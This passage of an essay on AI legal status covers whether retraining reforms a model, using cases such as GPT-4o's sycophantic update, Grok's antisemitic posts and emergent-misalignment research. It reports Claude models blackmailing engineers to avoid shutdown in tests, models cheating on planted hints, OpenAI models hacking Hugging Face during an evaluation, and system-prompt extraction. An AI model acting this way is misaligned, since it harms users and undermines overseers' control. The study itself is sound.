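### Legal identity or duties without a company

In an A-corp, the company is a legal person, but the AI that runs it is not. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of legal person: fictional persons, such as companies, which the law creates and can abolish, and non-fictional persons, such as human beings, which the law recognises because of what they already are. Some countries have created legal persons to represent rivers, but Alexander and colleagues point out that the person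 is an organisation with rights and duties concerning the river, not the river itself. An A-corp is related to its managing model in much the same way.

Alexander and colleagues think treating every future AI system as an object could make the law incoherent, for example if people wanted to marry their companion robots or leave them money. They discuss giving sufficiently advanced and distinct systems a "legal identity", the status people normally get through birth registration. Under international law, this status brings rights such as the right to life and freedom from slavery.

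If each model had its own legal identity, old claims would be harder to settle. The cyclist would have a claim against model A, which might have no money and might no longer be running. Someone would also have to decide whether a copy of model A owed the same debt. And if model A had a right to life, the owner might not be free to delete it. These problems are good reasons not to rely on legal identity to compensate victims, though they wouldn't justify denying rights to a being that deserved them.

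A third possibility is to give AI systems legal duties but no property. Arbel and colleagues cite work by Cullen O'Keefe and others on designing AI agents to obey human laws. Such a duty could have stopped model A from cancelling the inspections if the law required them, and the developers of models B and C could build in the same duty. But a model with duties and no assets can't pay a cyclist. It would also fit awkwardly into legal systems that, as Alexander and colleagues explain, mostly divide the world into persons, who have rights and duties, and objects, which have neither.

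| Approach | Who could answer in 2032 for model A's decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for humans only | The owner, user or developer | None of them may have been able to prevent the harm |
| A-corp | The company | It may have too little money |
| Legal identity for each AI | Model A, if it still exists | Model A may have no money, and copies confuse the claim |
| Duties for AI agents without personhood | Humans or companies, under other rules | The AI itself can't pay |

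These approaches can work together. Larch could be an A-corp with compulsory insurance, its models could have a duty to follow safety law, and its owner could be personally liable for ignoring a warning about the brakes.

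## Whether retraining a model counts as reform

Larch's owner could tell the court that model A is gone and that model C would have kept the brake inspections. Wren's firm could point out that its assistant now gives the right warning about the two medicines. Both would be claiming reform, but what has reformed could be the company, the model or neither.

A better model doesn't reduce what the company owes the user who went to hospital in March. It matters more for prevention, and it might affect how much blame or punishment the company deserves. The separate question of whether it could lessen the model's own responsibility arises only if a model can be responsible for anything.

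### Finding the fault

Diamantis would end a company's criminal liability once it had removed the fault behind its crime. One can examine an AI developer's fix the same way, by identifying what caused the harm and checking whether it is still there. In Wren's case, the cause could be in several places.

| Cause of Wren's wrong answer | A change that could remove it | A change that would leave it in place |
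|---|---|---|
| The weights | Retraining that corrects the mistake | A new instruction in the system prompt |
| The system prompt | Rewriting the prompt | A new model with the old prompt |
| The reward used in training | Changing the reward before the next training run | Going back to an older model and then training it with the same reward |
| A missing test or safeguard | Adding one | Any change to the model alone |

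These causes can combine. A bad reward can produce bad weights, which then reach users because nobody ran the right test.

### OpenAI's over-agreeable update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal (a score that training pushes a model to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited the flattery.

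The usual tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. On 27 April it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The faulty weights were therefore out of service within days, but no model had reformed, because OpenAI had gone back to a version that never had the fault. The company's way of choosing rewards and approving releases needed reform. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the user figures looked good. In September 2026 it withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports. That is only weak evidence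 that it kept its 2025 promises, since one decision about a different model doesn't show how the company handles sycophancy.

Outsiders had trouble identifying the cause. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted the updated model's system prompt. He compared it with the prompt after the rollback and found changes that could have caused the flattery. But OpenAI had rewritten the prompt that Sunday as an emergency repair, so some of the differences may have come from the repair rather than the original fault.

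### Grok and the instructions xAI blamed

In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a faulty system prompt, not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The prompt mistakenly included an outdated instruction, which led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that the code was live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI dated the change to the night of 7 July and said it had since removed the code and restructured the system.

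If that account is complete, xAI removed the fault when it removed the code. But instructions affect a chatbot's answers only through its weights. Czopek (2025) concludes in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Grok's training probably played a part too. She also notes that a few days earlier xAI had updated Grok's published instructions to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

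Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) give another reason for doubt in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, with a system prompt in every training example telling it that it was malicious and evil. Developers use such "inoculation prompts" in the hope that the model will link the bad behaviour to the prompt and behave well without it. The researchers then tried a prompt much like the one xAI blamed, beginning "You tell it like it is". The fine-tuned models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions especially often under this prompt, while ordinary GPT-4.1 did not.

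This doesn't show that anything was wrong with Grok's weights. But the same instructions can be harmless with one model and harmful with another, so xAI couldn't rule out a problem with the weights just by finding a bad prompt. It could have run the old instructions on other models to see whether they also praised Hitler.

### A harmless fault that outlived its cause

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced a fault in ChatGPT, whose mentions of goblins rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Two-thirds of the mentions appeared in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, though these made up only 2.5% of all responses. In 76% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for that personality favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit had also spread to answers given without the Nerdy prompt.

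OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more than its predecessor, although it never had that personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions. It also published a command that lets users run Codex without the instruction.

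By late April, OpenAI had corrected the process that caused the fault but was using a prompt to hide the fault in its current model. This hardly matters when the fault is a habit of mentioning goblins. If the habit had been recommending dangerous drug combinations, OpenAI would have had a good claim to have reformed as a company while still selling an unreformed model.

### Whether retraining removes a trait or hides it

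Researchers have mostly studied this in cases of *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example makes it misbehave broadly. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code may, for instance, praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI researchers retrained a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Only about 120 examples of secure code cut its share of misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice cut it to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice had suppressed the broad misbehaviour more effectively than it did the insecure coding.

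*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to distrust such quick recoveries. The researchers trained a model on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. It recovered after about 40 good examples and seemed to resist the second round of bad advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again.

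Dubiński and colleagues tried much more retraining, with up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Afterwards, a GPT-4o model previously trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With a system prompt requiring answers formatted like code, which resembled the bad training, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%, or roughly ten answers in 2,400. The retraining had therefore removed most of the problem, but a developer who tested the model only with the standard questions would have thought it had removed nearly all of it.

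Later training can also partly undo a fix. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers cut this to 3.8%, but it rose to 14.8% after training on another 18,000 examples of insecure code. A second method, which starts the model partway through a bad answer and rewards it for turning back, cut the rate to 1%, and it stayed below 2% after the same insecure-code training.

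He and colleagues also trained models to cheat by following planted hints to wrong answers. After ordinary fine-tuning against cheating, one model still followed the hint in 5.9% of the cases where it could otherwise answer correctly. Training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples raised this to 11.1%, but the broad misbehaviour hardly changed after unrelated training. A firm that fixes a fault might therefore partly bring it back with a later, unrelated update, depending on the fault.

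*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) found that retraining often made models slightly less useful and occasionally made them less safe.

### What would show that a fix had worked

The obvious evidence of reform is a test for the original failure. Wren's firm could ask the retrained model about the two medicines 1,000 times. If it got no wrong answers, it could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below about 0.3%, provided the test questions resembled users' questions. But if 100,000 users asked, a rate just under that limit would still mean nearly 300 wrong answers.

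The firm would also need tests in different settings, because a developer can train a model to pass a particular test. Anthropic had this problem with simulated dilemmas in which its models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the assistant also explained its values reduced it to about 3%.

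Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas like those in the tests. The model's blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues got better results across a broad assessment by training a model to advise users on the users' own ethical dilemmas. However, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports new failures in later models from several companies in new simulated settings.

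Measurements of a model's internal activations can sometimes detect changes that don't appear in its answers. In OpenAI's misalignment experiments, an activation pattern the researchers called a "toxic persona" became stronger when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Vo and colleagues' owl models likewise still showed a shift in their activations when a prompt stopped them from mentioning owls.

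*DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared models that had the same safety training, some of which had first trained on 1,000 harmful answers. After the safety training, both kinds complied with almost none of the harmful requests in a standard test. The researchers translated each model's activations into the 20 words they most strongly suggested, and counted words for harmful goals or methods. Models with a harmful past had more of them on average, though the largest average gap was only about 0.1 words in 20. A model also has to recognise phishing to refuse to help with it, so these words needn't indicate a bad disposition. When the researchers then trained both kinds on harmful answers, the models with a harmful past got worse faster at first, which is stronger evidence of such a disposition.

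None of these measurements can prove that a model has no faults, because researchers usually have to know which trait to look for. The measurements are most useful when a developer has already admitted a particular fault and wants to show that it is gone.

Outside auditors can check whether the developer has chosen convenient tests. After OpenAI models hacked into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, the evaluator METR and Redwood Research published their own report in August 2026, alongside OpenAI's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report, unlike METR's, quoted almost none of the models' reasoning. An auditor of Wren would need the March weights and prompt as well as the new ones, to check whether a test the new model passed would have caught the old fault.

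### How the law treats a later fix

Suppose the user sues in an American federal court and wants to tell the jury that the firm replaced Wren's model in June. Jurors might infer that the old model was faulty. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars the user from presenting a later change that would have made the injury less likely as proof of negligence, a defective product or the need for a warning.

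Lawyers call this the rule on *subsequent remedial measures*, and its main purpose is to avoid discouraging repairs. If every repair counted as an admission of fault, a firm facing a lawsuit might leave a dangerous product unrepaired until the case was over. A repair is also weak proof of fault, since even a careful firm may make one after an accident it couldn't have foreseen.

The rule has limits. If Wren's firm told the jury that no safer model was possible in March, the user could point to the June model in reply. The rule also covers only measures taken after the plaintiff's injury. If the firm left the old model running in one app and it harmed somebody in July, that person could use the June replacement as evidence. Several federal courts have held that the rule protects a repair but not an investigation into what went wrong. OpenAI's public statement that releasing the GPT-4o update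 was "the wrong call" might therefore get less protection than the rollback. That could discourage companies from publishing the detailed accounts that let outsiders judge whether they have reformed.

States have different rules on when a plaintiff can use later repairs as evidence against a defendant. In 1974 the Supreme Court of California refused to apply the state's rule against such evidence to claims of strict liability for defective products, partly because a mass producer has strong reasons to fix its product anyway. The developer of an AI assistant with millions of users seems to have similar reasons.

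Rule 407 stops a fix from counting against the firm but doesn't reduce what the firm owes. The EU's new product liability directive takes a similar approach. In an American criminal case, a quick fix would affect prosecutors' decisions more than it would affect the fine calculation.

### Whether the model itself could reform

A developer can change a model much faster than a company can change its culture. OpenAI replaced a faulty model in about a day, whereas Rolls-Royce needed a new board and executive team. A developer can also test the old and new models side by side. But this speed makes evidence of reform go out of date sooner, because a test covers only the version tested.

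The larger difference is who carries out the reform. When the dye company appointed a safety officer in 1975, its own board saw the fault and corrected it. Wren's model didn't notice its mistake, decide to change or ask for retraining. The closest corporate parallel is a court ordering a bank to drop its sales quota, but the bank's own staff still have to carry out the order and may come to agree with it.

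If a model could be blameworthy, whether retraining reduced its blame would depend on what blame is for. Khoury and Matheson think blame fades as the flaw behind an act disappears. On that view, retraining would presumably reduce the model's blame if it removed the flaw rather than just hiding it, no matter who did the retraining. Someone who thinks wrongdoers must earn a reduction in blame would disagree. If a doctor cures a violent man's temper with a drug he never agreed to take, the man is less dangerous, but he has done nothing to deserve credit.

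Retraining that teaches reasons, like Anthropic's, looks more like moral education than like giving someone a drug. Other people shape children's values too, and we still give adults credit for acting on the values they were taught. But Kutasov and colleagues measured the models' behavior and did not try to show that the models had accepted the reasons as their own. Even a model that had accepted them couldn't make amends by itself. Wren's firm could start making amends by writing to every user who had asked about the two medicines.
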